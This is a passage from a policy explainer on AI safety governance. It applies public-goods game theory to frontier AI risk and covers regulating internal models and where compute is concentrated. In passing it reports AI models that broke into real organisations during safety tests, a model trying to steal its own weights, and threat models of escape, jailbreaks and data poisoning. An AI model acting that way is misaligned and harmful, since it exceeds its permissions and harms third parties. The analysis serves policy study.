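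The second gap is timing. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, because no customers need that model to stay the same. A quarterly report may therefore describe a model that has since changed a great deal. In Europe, developers must reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

The last gap is that regulators have little information about internal models. When a product misbehaves, users complain, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model misbehave. Regulators therefore depend on what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them. The federal proposal would let officials demand code and weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where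 government inspectors work on site.

An information duty alone would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins, since the developers didn't know what their models were doing at the time. But the duty would help other governments and companies afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents, the earliest from April. Both companies published their findings, but a less scrupulous developer might have kept quiet.

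### Hasn't most harm come after release?

Fraud, fake nude pictures and faulty advice come overwhelmingly from models that people can already use. The break-ins of 2026 did little damage by comparison. The worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports that judgement, although METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. A regulator with few staff could reasonably question whether to assign them to models that nobody can buy.

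Harm from released models is more likely to be reported, because millions of people use them and can say what went wrong, whereas the organisations that Anthropic contacted learned of the break-ins only because the company told them. Released models also have far more users, so they would cause more incidents even if each use were safer. Incident counts are therefore weak evidence of where a rare catastrophe would start. The risk of losing control of a model may well be higher before release, because the developer is then running its newest model with fewer safeguards and more access.

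The objection is much stronger for misuse. A terrorist who wants a model's help with a virus must wait for its release, unless they steal the weights or work for the developer. Safeguards on the released version are therefore still the main defence against outsiders, and duties that apply before release should supplement them.

Such duties can also create danger if regulators draft them badly. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all carrying out safety tests when their models attacked real organisations. A law that only required more testing before release would create more chances for the same accident. Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. A duty to test should include a duty to contain the test, and the government of the country where the computers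 are located is best placed to check the containment.

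## What do weakest-link, best-shot and summed safety mean?

An aggregation rule describes how countries' separate efforts combine into the protection they all share. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good, such as this protection, was the total of what everyone contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the smallest or the largest contribution can set the level for everyone instead. The rule also affects how hard each country tries, because the same effort can be decisive or useless depending on the rule.

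### Three rules on one island

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) recounts Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a dike around a circular island. Suppose three countries, North, East and West, share the island, and each builds the dike along its own coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point and floods all three. If they build to 2, 5 and 8 metres, the island has 2 metres of protection, and the extra height on the other two coasts is wasted.

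The countries also run pumps to drain a shared plain. Drainage is a summed good because a pump removes as much water whoever owns it. If the countries install 2, 5 and 8 pumps, the plain has 15. Finally, each country broadcasts storm warnings, which are a best-shot good because everyone on the island can listen to the most accurate service. If the three services score 2, 5 and 8 for accuracy, everyone gets warnings that score 8.

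| Rule | Shared level X | Level for efforts of 2, 5 and 8 | On the island | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | Pumps | Cutting greenhouse gases |
| Weakest link | The smallest x | 2 | Dike | Eradicating a disease, such as smallpox |
| Best shot | The largest x | 8 | Storm warnings | Discovering a cure |

Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions are summed, because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Finding a cure follows the best-shot rule, because once one laboratory has succeeded, the failed attempts of the others add nothing. Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule to apply where each member has a veto on the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain, and the best-shot rule to apply where anyone's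 effort might win a single prize.

The same kind of defense can follow any of the three rules, as Varian shows with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A city's safety may depend on the total work its builders put into one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or, if the city has several walls, on the highest of them.

### The dike as a game

A simple formula gives each country's net gain from the dike:

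b × min(x) − c × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the height that the country builds, min(x) is the lowest height on the island, b is what a metre of protection is worth to the country, and c is what a metre of dike costs it. Let b be 3 and c be 2 for all three countries, and suppose that no flood rises above 10 metres. If North and East have each built 5 metres, West has these choices:

| West builds | Island's protection | Benefit to West | Cost to West | Net gain |
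|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 4 metres | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 metres | 5 metres | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 metres | 5 metres | 15 | 12 | 3 |

West and its neighbours each do best by building to the same height as the others. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium when no country can gain by changing its own choice alone, and here every common height from zero to 10 metres is one. Each country gains 10 if they all build to 10 metres and nothing if none of them builds. But a country that built a metre by itself would pay 2 and still be flooded, so the countries could remain without a dike indefinitely, although all of them want one.

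Now suppose West is mostly hills, so a metre of protection is worth only 1 to it (b = 1). A metre of dike still costs West 2 (c = 2), so it builds nothing, whatever its neighbours do. North and East then get no protection from their own dikes, so they stop building too.

In reality the first metre of dike usually does more good than the tenth, so a reluctant country may build a little before it stops. Caparrós and Finus (2020) analyse this more general case in *The Corona-Pandemic*. Each country has a preferred height, which it would choose if it alone determined the island's protection. Any shared height from zero up to the lowest of these is an equilibrium. If West prefers 3 metres, North 8 and East 9, they can settle on any height from zero to 3 metres.

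Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. A country that skimps on its dike floods itself along with its neighbours, so it can't free-ride on their efforts. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty. Varian's model supports this optimism when members are identical, because the best equilibrium is then what a planner acting for everyone would choose, however many members there are.

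There is much less reason for this optimism when members differ. Varian shows that the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then determines a weakest-link system's reliability. If members' costs vary at random, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost. Summed systems become more reliable, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a very low cost.

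### Why pumps and storm warnings invite free riding

Suppose a pump costs 2 and is worth 1 to each of the three countries. Its total benefit of 3 exceeds its cost, so they should install it. But the country that pays for it gets back only half its cost. If each country installed ten pumps, each would receive 30 in benefits at a cost of 20. If one country installed none while the others installed ten each, it would receive 20 and pay nothing. Each country is better off leaving the pumps to the others, so the plain stays wet. This is free riding, and it is the usual reason governments provide too little of a summed good.

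With diminishing returns, some member usually installs a few pumps. In Varian's model, it is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and the others free-ride. The total number of pumps is always too small, because that member ignores the benefit to the others. The pumps may also cost more than necessary, because the member that benefits most isn't necessarily the one that can build them most cheaply.

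Storm warnings are worse in one respect, because a second service is useless if the first is better. Suppose a good service costs 4 and is worth 5 to each country. If East runs one, East gains 1 while North and West gain 5 each. Each country would rather another ran the service, and if they all wait, nobody gets any warnings. If the service costs 6, no country will run it alone, although it would be worth 15 to the three together. Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than under summation, and considerably milder under the weakest-link rule.

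Paying somebody else to provide a public good can make everyone better off. In *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2006) give an example with two people who each have an income of 8. Each person's well-being is the income they keep multiplied by the level of the public good. In one equilibrium, the first person spends 4 on the good and gets 16 (4 × 4), while the second spends nothing and gets 32 (8 × 4). If the first person instead gives 4 to the second, the second has 12, spends 6 on the good and gets 36 (6 × 6), while the first gets 24 (4 × 6). Both are better off, and they no longer have to decide who will provide the good.

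A best-shot good has the advantage of needing only one willing country. East can broadcast warnings whatever the other two do, whereas the dike needs all three countries.

### Goods between the extremes

Few real dangers follow the minimum rule exactly. On an island with a ridge down the middle, for example, a high dike in the east might keep some land dry even if the sea broke through in the west. Economists call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution matters most but effort above the minimum still does some good. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats keeping out foreign pests as a weaker-link good. Careless inspection at one port does the most damage, but careful inspection elsewhere still reduces the number of pests that get in.

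In a correction to his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. If every weight is 1, the good is summed. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have zero, it is weakest-link. Weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, dikes of 2, 5 and 8 metres are worth 2 + 2.5 + 2, or 6.5. Another metre on the lowest dike adds 1 to this total, while another metre on the highest adds only ¼.

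Cornes and Hartley use a single formula for the whole range, which with equal weights is:

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well one country's effort can replace another's. When ρ is 1, efforts of 2, 5 and 8 give 15, their sum. When ρ is 10, they give about 8.01, close to the largest effort, and when ρ is −10, they give almost exactly 2, the smallest. Large positive values of ρ describe "better-shot" goods, for which the largest effort matters most but others help. Arce and Sandler's example is the polio vaccine, because the second-best of the two vaccines still brought benefits.

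If a country's neighbours can partly make up for its slackness, it has more reason to be slack. Weaker-link goods are therefore not necessarily easier to provide, even though a laggard does less damage. Arce and Sandler work through a game in which two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each has a net gain of 4. But a country that cuts back to 1 unit saves 2 and loses only 1.5 in benefits, so it cuts back. Its neighbour then does better by contributing nothing. The game ends with one country contributing 1 unit for a net gain of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3.

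That result depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra unit of effort falls. In a version of the game with weaker diminishing returns, full contributions by both countries are an equilibrium, but so are several worse outcomes. Adding a third country to the first version also creates equilibria in which two countries contribute 2 units and the other contributes 1.

Cornes and Hartley find a similar loss even when effort above the minimum hardly counts. Three countries that each have an income of 12 and value the good as in the two-person example above could all contribute 6 under the strict minimum rule. Under a weaker-link rule each contributes 3, however closely the rule approaches the minimum. When contributions are equal under this rule, a country that raises its own alone adds only a third as much protection as all three would by raising theirs together, so it stops at 3. Under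 the strict rule it would stay at 6, because any cut would reduce everyone's protection by the full amount.

### What people did in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can show whether people find the good equilibrium of a weakest-link game. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules with players who moved in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

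But these games had two players who took turns, which removes most of the difficulty. Varian shows that when one player moves first and the other can see its choice, the only equilibrium of the weakest-link game is the best one. The first player can build high knowing that the second will match it, up to the height that the less willing of them prefers. Gillet and Van Vugt note that people also did well in three-player games but had trouble in larger groups.

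The economist John Van Huyck and colleagues introduced the standard test for larger groups in 1990. It is the dike game with different numbers. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without seeing the others' choices. A player earns 60 points, plus 20 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 times their own number. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 1 always earns 70, but a player who picks 7 earns only 10 if anyone else picks 1.

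Everyone should pick 7, but Caparrós and Finus report that choices fell from round to round in their experiments, as in many others. The average dropped below 2, and the lowest number in the group soon came close to 1.

The players had good reason to be cautious. Suppose the others will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then pays better than picking 1 only if the chance that they all pick 7 is above one half. With a single partner, a player needs to be just over 50% sure that the partner will pick 7. With seven others who decide independently, the player needs to be about 91% sure of each. A few players who make mistakes, or who expect others to make them, can therefore worsen the result for a group in which everybody wants the same thing.

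Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, added uncertainty about how much effort was needed. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Every member lost €15 if the group missed its contribution threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least 15 tokens in some groups. In others, a computer drew the minimum at random from 10 to 20, and the players knew only the range. Under summation, the group's total had to reach 150 tokens, or an unknown number from 100 to 200. The students first played without communicating, then played again in new groups after everyone had made a non-binding pledge. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

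| | Known threshold, no pledges | Known threshold, pledges | Uncertain threshold, no pledges | Uncertain threshold, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

When players knew the target and could make pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups. When the target was uncertain, the weakest-link groups nearly always failed, although their average contribution hardly changed. About 5% of players now contributed nothing, and the others could not make up for them. In four of the ten groups, at least one person contributed so little that failure was certain. Even when the target's range was only 14 to 16 tokens, the success rate fell to 46%, although players could have guaranteed success by contributing 16 each.

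In theory, uncertainty should have done more harm under summation. With the wide range, the only equilibrium in which all players contribute equally under summation is one where they contribute nothing, while the weakest-link game keeps its good equilibria. But among the students, uncertainty did more harm in the weakest-link game. The weakest-link result seems firmer than the summation result, because earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that an uncertain threshold cut success under summation from 80% to 7%. Players in one of those experiments contributed only about half of what they had pledged, whereas the Vienna students mostly kept their pledges.

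All the players in each of these games faced the same payoffs, so each stood to gain if the whole group contributed. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiments about mistrust among willing partners, but very little about a partner like hilly West.

### Doubt and unwillingness

An island may lack a dike for either of two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is a coordination failure, in which every country would build if it were sure the others would, but none is sure enough to start. The second is an unwilling member, a country that would refuse to build even if it knew the others were building.

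Assurance can fix a coordination failure, and it needn't take much effort. One country can build first where the others can see it, or they can all announce a clear target or sign a treaty that takes effect only once everyone has joined. Caparrós and Finus describe an experiment that worked similarly to such a treaty. Players in the game with numbers from 1 to 7 could form a team, each member proposed a number, and the team automatically played the lowest proposal. A member could therefore propose 7 without the risk that a teammate would play a lower number. Players confirmed their teams about 90% of the time, and the lowest number was typically between 4 and 7 instead of close to 1. Players outside the team could still lower the result, and the teams didn't always reach 7.

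None of this would persuade West to build when a metre of protection is worth 1 to it and costs it 2. West already believes its neighbours and still doesn't want to build. North and East can pay West to build, put pressure on it or find a way to do without it.

Payment makes sense here because a metre of dike all round the island costs 6 and is worth 7 (3 to North, 3 to East and 1 to West). If North and East each pay West 0.6 for every metre it builds, each of them gains 0.4 per metre and West gains 0.2. The deal needs no outside enforcement, because if East stops paying, West receives too little to cover its loss and stops building, and East loses its own protection. But if the dike cost West 6 per metre, the total cost would be 10, more than the benefit of 7, and the three countries would be better off not building it.

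Caparrós and Finus's theory of treaties generalises this example. Without payments, no treaty that raises the level of protection can last, because the least willing country is worse off under it and leaves. With payments, a treaty between that country and any one partner gives neither a reason to leave. Even a treaty of all countries can last if one of them wants much more protection than the rest and pays them to stay. However, the differences between countries that make a treaty stable also tend to make its gains small.

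Large treaties are harder to sustain for summed goods. A country that leaves a pump agreement still benefits from the remaining members' pumps. Caparrós and Finus (2016) note in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* that typically only small agreements on summed goods are stable.

North and East might pressure West by closing their markets to it until it builds. If West would lose more from this than the 10 it loses on a full dike, it will build, but it will be worse off than if nobody had proposed a dike. It will also have a motive to use cheap materials, so North and East will need to inspect its work.

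Liability is a legal form of pressure, but Varian finds that strict liability, under which a member pays for the damage however careful it was, doesn't work in general for weakest-link goods. A country that expects full compensation for a flood has no reason to maintain its own dike, and the whole system fails if any dike does. A negligence rule works better. Under it, a member pays only if it falls below a level of due care set by a court.

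Exclusion means changing who shares the danger, and it depends on being able to build a barrier. North and East could build a wall along their land border with West, which would be worthwhile if it cost them less than West's cooperation. Caparrós and Finus report that in laboratory games, players who could exclude others from their group reached the best outcome. But they doubt that closing borders could work for long against a pandemic in such a connected world.

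Before choosing a remedy, North and East have to find out whether West is unwilling to build its dike or only unsure of its neighbours. They can't tell from the unbuilt dike, and West knows its own costs better than they do. If West expects to be paid, it may pretend to be unwilling when it is only unsure. Private information about costs is harmful even without bargaining over payments. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when only the members know their own costs, even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient.

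## Is preventing an AI catastrophe a weakest-link problem?

Some parts of preventing an AI catastrophe follow the weakest-link rule, like the dike around the island: the world is only as safe as its least careful developer. The risk of accidents is closer to a sum across developers. Some people who worry about a catastrophe think the weakest-link rule describes the whole problem. If they are right, a government that regulates its own developers strictly achieves little until every other host country (a country where developers train or run frontier models) does the same. Otherwise, the leading countries can do a good deal by themselves.

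### The argument

The argument needs three premises:

- A single unsafe AI system can cause a catastrophe that reaches every country.
- Other people and other AI systems can't contain it.
- Any frontier developer could produce such a system.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, combines similar ideas from Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Allan Dafoe, Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A single well-intentioned organisation might misjudge its model and cause a catastrophe. Developers may learn how to build powerful AI well before anyone learns how to make it safe, so the rest of the world may have no protection ready. Capabilities also spread quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within about six more months, roughly six developers had one.

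Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, compare AI models to viruses, arguing that most will be safe but one "breakout" model is enough to wreak havoc. They conclude that international rules must be "impermeable", because a single defection could let a dangerous model escape. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty along these lines that would stop research towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

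Each premise is true of some dangers and doubtful for others. One system could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it helps someone make a contagious virus, or if it can copy itself faster than people can shut it down. But BlueDot Impact also describes a catastrophe in which many businesses deploy moderately capable systems that together take control away from people. The danger would then depend on how many businesses deployed them. As for containment, the maintainer of the software project in AISI's July 2026 accident refused the malicious code, although a more capable model might have found another way in.

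### Three countries and a formula

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that only the least careful country matters. Suppose three countries host frontier developers, and pᵢ is the probability that developers in country i cause a global catastrophe over some period. If the risks are independent, the world escapes only if all three countries avoid causing one, so the chance of escape is the product of their separate chances:

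total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The formula for any number of countries is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means "multiply together". The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| | Risk in each country | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1%, 1%, 10% | 11.8% |
| Both careful countries halve their risk | 0.5%, 0.5%, 10% | 10.9% |
| The lax country halves its risk | 1%, 1%, 5% | 6.9% |

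Under a strict weakest-link rule, the total risk would start at 10%, and the careful countries could not lower it. In this example, their efforts reduce the total by almost a percentage point, because small independent risks roughly add up (1% + 1% + 10% is 12%, close to 11.8%). Preventing accidents is therefore more like installing pumps than building a dike.

The lax country matters most in this example because it has the most risk to remove. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total to 10.8%, while the same cut in a careful country lowers it to 10.9%. If each country's risk were 4%, the total would be 11.5%, and halving the risk in any one would lower the total to 9.7%. A lax country may still be the best place to start, since it probably hasn't taken the cheap precautions yet.

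The least careful country also isn't necessarily the most dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape their control. Training a model stronger than any before it adds a further danger, since nobody yet knows its properties.

Suppose the leading country's models would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and its safeguards remove three-quarters of that risk, leaving 5%. A laggard has no safeguards, but its models are much weaker and carry only a 2% risk, less than half the leader's. Eliminating the laggard's risk would leave a total risk of 5%, while halving the leader's would leave just under 4.5%.

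Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, consider independent risks like these, and also a case where only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. In that case each developer's risk is weighted by its chance of winning. If the lax country in the table had a 10% chance of winning and the careful ones 45% each, total risk would be 1.9% instead of 11.8%. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from two rival companies, which shows that accidents can happen before anyone wins the race. A catastrophe might be possible only after someone wins, if it requires a level of capability that only the first developer to reach it would have.

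Misuse fits the weakest-link argument much better than accidents do, because a criminal can choose which model to use. If five models could help a criminal design a virus and four refuse, the criminal will use the fifth. Stronger safeguards on the other four achieve little unless the fifth is hard to find or use. But this applies only to models capable enough to help, so a careless developer with a weak model doesn't lower anyone's protection.

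### When failures share a cause

The formula assumes that we can learn nothing about the other countries from what happens in one. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the same assumption for a group of AI systems run by one developer. A developer that sees one system try to steal its own weights will watch similar systems more closely. Rival companies can also learn from each other, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's break-in. Such warnings make a later catastrophe less likely than the formula implies.

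Developers can also share weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, gives several examples. Someone could poison training data that every developer uses, or find a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on all their models. Malicious instructions could also spread from one AI agent to another. There is little research on such problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked for papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics and found only six on the collective safety of many AI systems.

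Shared causes of failure can bring total risk closer to the weakest-link rule. Suppose the lax country has every flaw that threatens the two careful countries, so they would fail only if it failed too. Total risk then equals the lax country's risk, 10%. Halving the careful countries' risks doesn't change the total, while halving the lax country's risk reduces it to 5%.

But a shared cause also gives all developers the same problem to fix. If poisoned data threatens all of them, the first to discover it can warn the others. Discovery is then a best-shot good, although each developer still has to remove the data from its own training.

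### What racing changes

The analysis so far has treated each country's risk as fixed, but developers may take more risks when they have rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research (making models stronger). A lab that devotes more computing power to capability research is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at one lab ruins all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

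| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to it. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the absolute values, though they also depend on assumptions.

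Gan adds up the labs' risks, much as the formula above in effect does, and assumes that the industry's total risk at any given speed stays the same as the number of labs grows. More labs therefore increase the danger only by moving faster. With three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, but gets the full benefit of a head start.

This is free riding on a summed good, with an added incentive because a lab that skimps on safety might win the market, whereas a country gains nothing by skimping on its dike. Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link goods therefore doesn't apply to developers in a race, even if one careless lab could ruin everyone.

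In Gan's model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule, and rivals don't necessarily follow its example. With three labs, when one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, but speed up if it is worth less. Requiring more safety research also helps less than expected, because the labs use some of the extra safety to race faster. When every lab raises its share of computing for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

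Helping the most careful lab can even increase the risk of disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that this often happens when computing is made cheaper for a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, partly because the rival may neglect safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy to a single lab reduces the risk, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. These results come from numerical tests of a simple model, mostly with two players, so they are more useful as a warning about subsidies than as a guide to setting them.

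A careless developer can also weaken the commitments of careful ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that under Anthropic's proposals a developer may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. A company would understandably want this exception, since its own safeguards may do little good if a rival has none. But North and East stopped building dikes for the same reason, because West had none. If enough developers adopt such exceptions, the least careful one could set the level of safeguards for all of them, even though the risks they create add up.

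### Can one developer's research protect everyone?

AI Impacts (2016), a research group, used the economist Scott Barrett's categories to classify the problem of safe superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. It treated the technical work of controlling such an AI as a "single best effort", Barrett's name for a best-shot good, and compared it to deflecting an asteroid. If one laboratory found a reliable method of control, every developer could use it. AI Impacts didn't classify any part of the problem it examined as a weakest-link good.

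Developers would still have to adopt the method, and they often neglect existing safety methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. A safety technique protects people only from the models that developers apply it to, unlike an asteroid defence, which protects everyone as soon as one country launches it.

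Better safety research can also encourage developers to take risks. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a model is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a company would keep a model shut down if it had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but would release it at 2%. A new technique that reduces the risk to 2% then leaves the public worse off, because without it the company would not have released the model.

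AI-assisted defence has a best-shot element too. If one company's model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maintainer can publish a fix for the whole world. But a hospital that doesn't install the fix remains exposed, however good the model was. A trustworthy and very capable AI system might also help people contain a runaway one. That would undermine the premise that nobody can contain an unsafe system, but the trustworthy system would have to exist first.

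### Resilience and restraint

Resilience means limiting the damage when prevention fails. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting their spread will be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a related case for improving resilience without extraordinary restrictions on what companies release.

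The three-country example shows why better defences are attractive. If they stopped half of all potential catastrophes, wherever those began, total risk would fall from 11.8% to 5.9%. That is a bigger reduction than halving the lax country's risk would achieve, and nobody would have to persuade the lax country to do anything.

Many of these defences are local goods. A country can keep backup controls for its power grid without asking any other government, and its own residents get most of the benefit. It still has to put those defences in place, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can guard against the risks. For other defences, such as factories that can make vaccines for several countries, protection depends on the sum of what countries contribute. Mengesha regards the ability to coordinate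 a response as a public good that companies underprovide, because they would bear the costs while the benefits spread widely.

Resilience helps least against the worst outcomes. Backup controls will keep the power on in hospitals after a cyberattack, but they won't stop a model that can defeat every defence people have prepared. Mengesha wants more investment in resilience but still thinks prevention offers the greater expected benefit against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

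Barrett has a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries provide by not doing something, such as not testing nuclear weapons. Mutual restraint needs little money but is hard to enforce, because a country can gain by breaking the agreement. AI Impacts applied the category to a future in which governments control AI development and each is tempted to keep the benefits of superintelligence for itself. Fear that a rival will do so could start a race in which governments neglect safety.

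Restraint on the speed of development seems to belong in this category too, though its effect on risk can depend on the form it takes. If three labs each slow down a little, the reductions in risk roughly add up, but if they agree never to build a certain kind of model, one violation could defeat the purpose. AI Impacts takes some hope from the taboo on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. But outsiders would notice a nuclear explosion, and they might not notice a company training a model.

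### Which rule fits which part?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) also divides the problem into parts. The paper draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health, and its 16 authors include researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese institutions. It suggests that shared safety standards need everyone's combined effort, while research breakthroughs are best-shot goods. For the weakest-link part, it recommends basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI.

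Blomquist and colleagues find it useful but risky to treat AI safety as a global public good. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could make the leading developers and their governments less accountable, even though they have the most power to prevent harm. Poorer countries may also fear that safety requirements will hold back their development. Sharing safety research can be dangerous too, because some of it also makes models more capable. The paper ends with questions for further research and doesn't recommend particular policies.

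Its warning about accountability is well founded if risk rises with capability, since the leading developers may then be the main source of danger as well as the best able to reduce it. A more detailed division would look like this:

- **Accidents and loss of control:** roughly summed across developers. The riskiest developer matters most, and it may be a careful leader.
- **Misuse by people who can choose their model:** close to weakest-link, but only among models capable enough to help.
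- **Flaws that all developers share:** best-shot to discover. Removing them is close to weakest-link if any one remaining copy could cause the same catastrophe.
- **Safety research:** best-shot to invent, but each developer has to apply it.
- **AI-assisted defence:** best-shot to find a flaw in software and write the repair, local to install it.
- **Resilience:** local for hospitals and power grids, summed for supplies that countries share.
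- **Restraint in a race:** summed when developers slow down by degrees, weakest-link when one violation is enough for disaster. In both cases a developer can gain by defecting.

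## How many countries can host frontier AI training, and does a small number help?

Developers in the United States and China do nearly all of the world's frontier training. This helps a good deal with accidents during training and internal use, because those two governments could set most of the rules needed to prevent them, and lax rules in the other 190 or so countries would matter little. The two are rivals, however, and may not agree on rules. The small number of hosts helps much less with misuse, because people in many other countries can run or modify a powerful model once its developer has published the weights.

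### What a frontier training run needs

Training takes chips, electricity, money and skilled staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the first three for Grok 4, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) released in July 2025. The training would have taken 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, more than three months. It used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 30,000 American homes use in a year, and cost $490 million.

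Newer models may have cost more, but developers publish little about them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and that chips and staff were the biggest expenses. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* shows that the power one run needs has risen twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, to more than 100 megawatts.

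The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. Much of the rest went on experiments to find out what worked. A newcomer also needs a data centre full of chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of one large Chinese data centre at $6.4 billion.

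Of the four ingredients, only the chips and the electricity have to be in the host country. Investors can send money from anywhere, and engineers in San Francisco can start a run in Texas or Abu Dhabi. A country with no AI researchers could become a host by buying enough chips and powering them.

### Where the chips are

The American share of the world's AI computing power, or compute, is about three-quarters on either of the two measures that count AI chips.

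| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | About 50% | About 22% | About 28% |

The cluster figures come from Epoch AI, and the figures for compute acquired since 2022 come from its *Geopolitics of AI*. The power shares are based on gigawatt estimates in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which cover data centres that do ordinary computing as well as AI. China's share of power is much larger than its share of AI compute, which suggests that it is short of good chips rather than buildings or electricity. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story on Epoch AI's data, reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by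 number, but that many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. The American lead is also growing, since the United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

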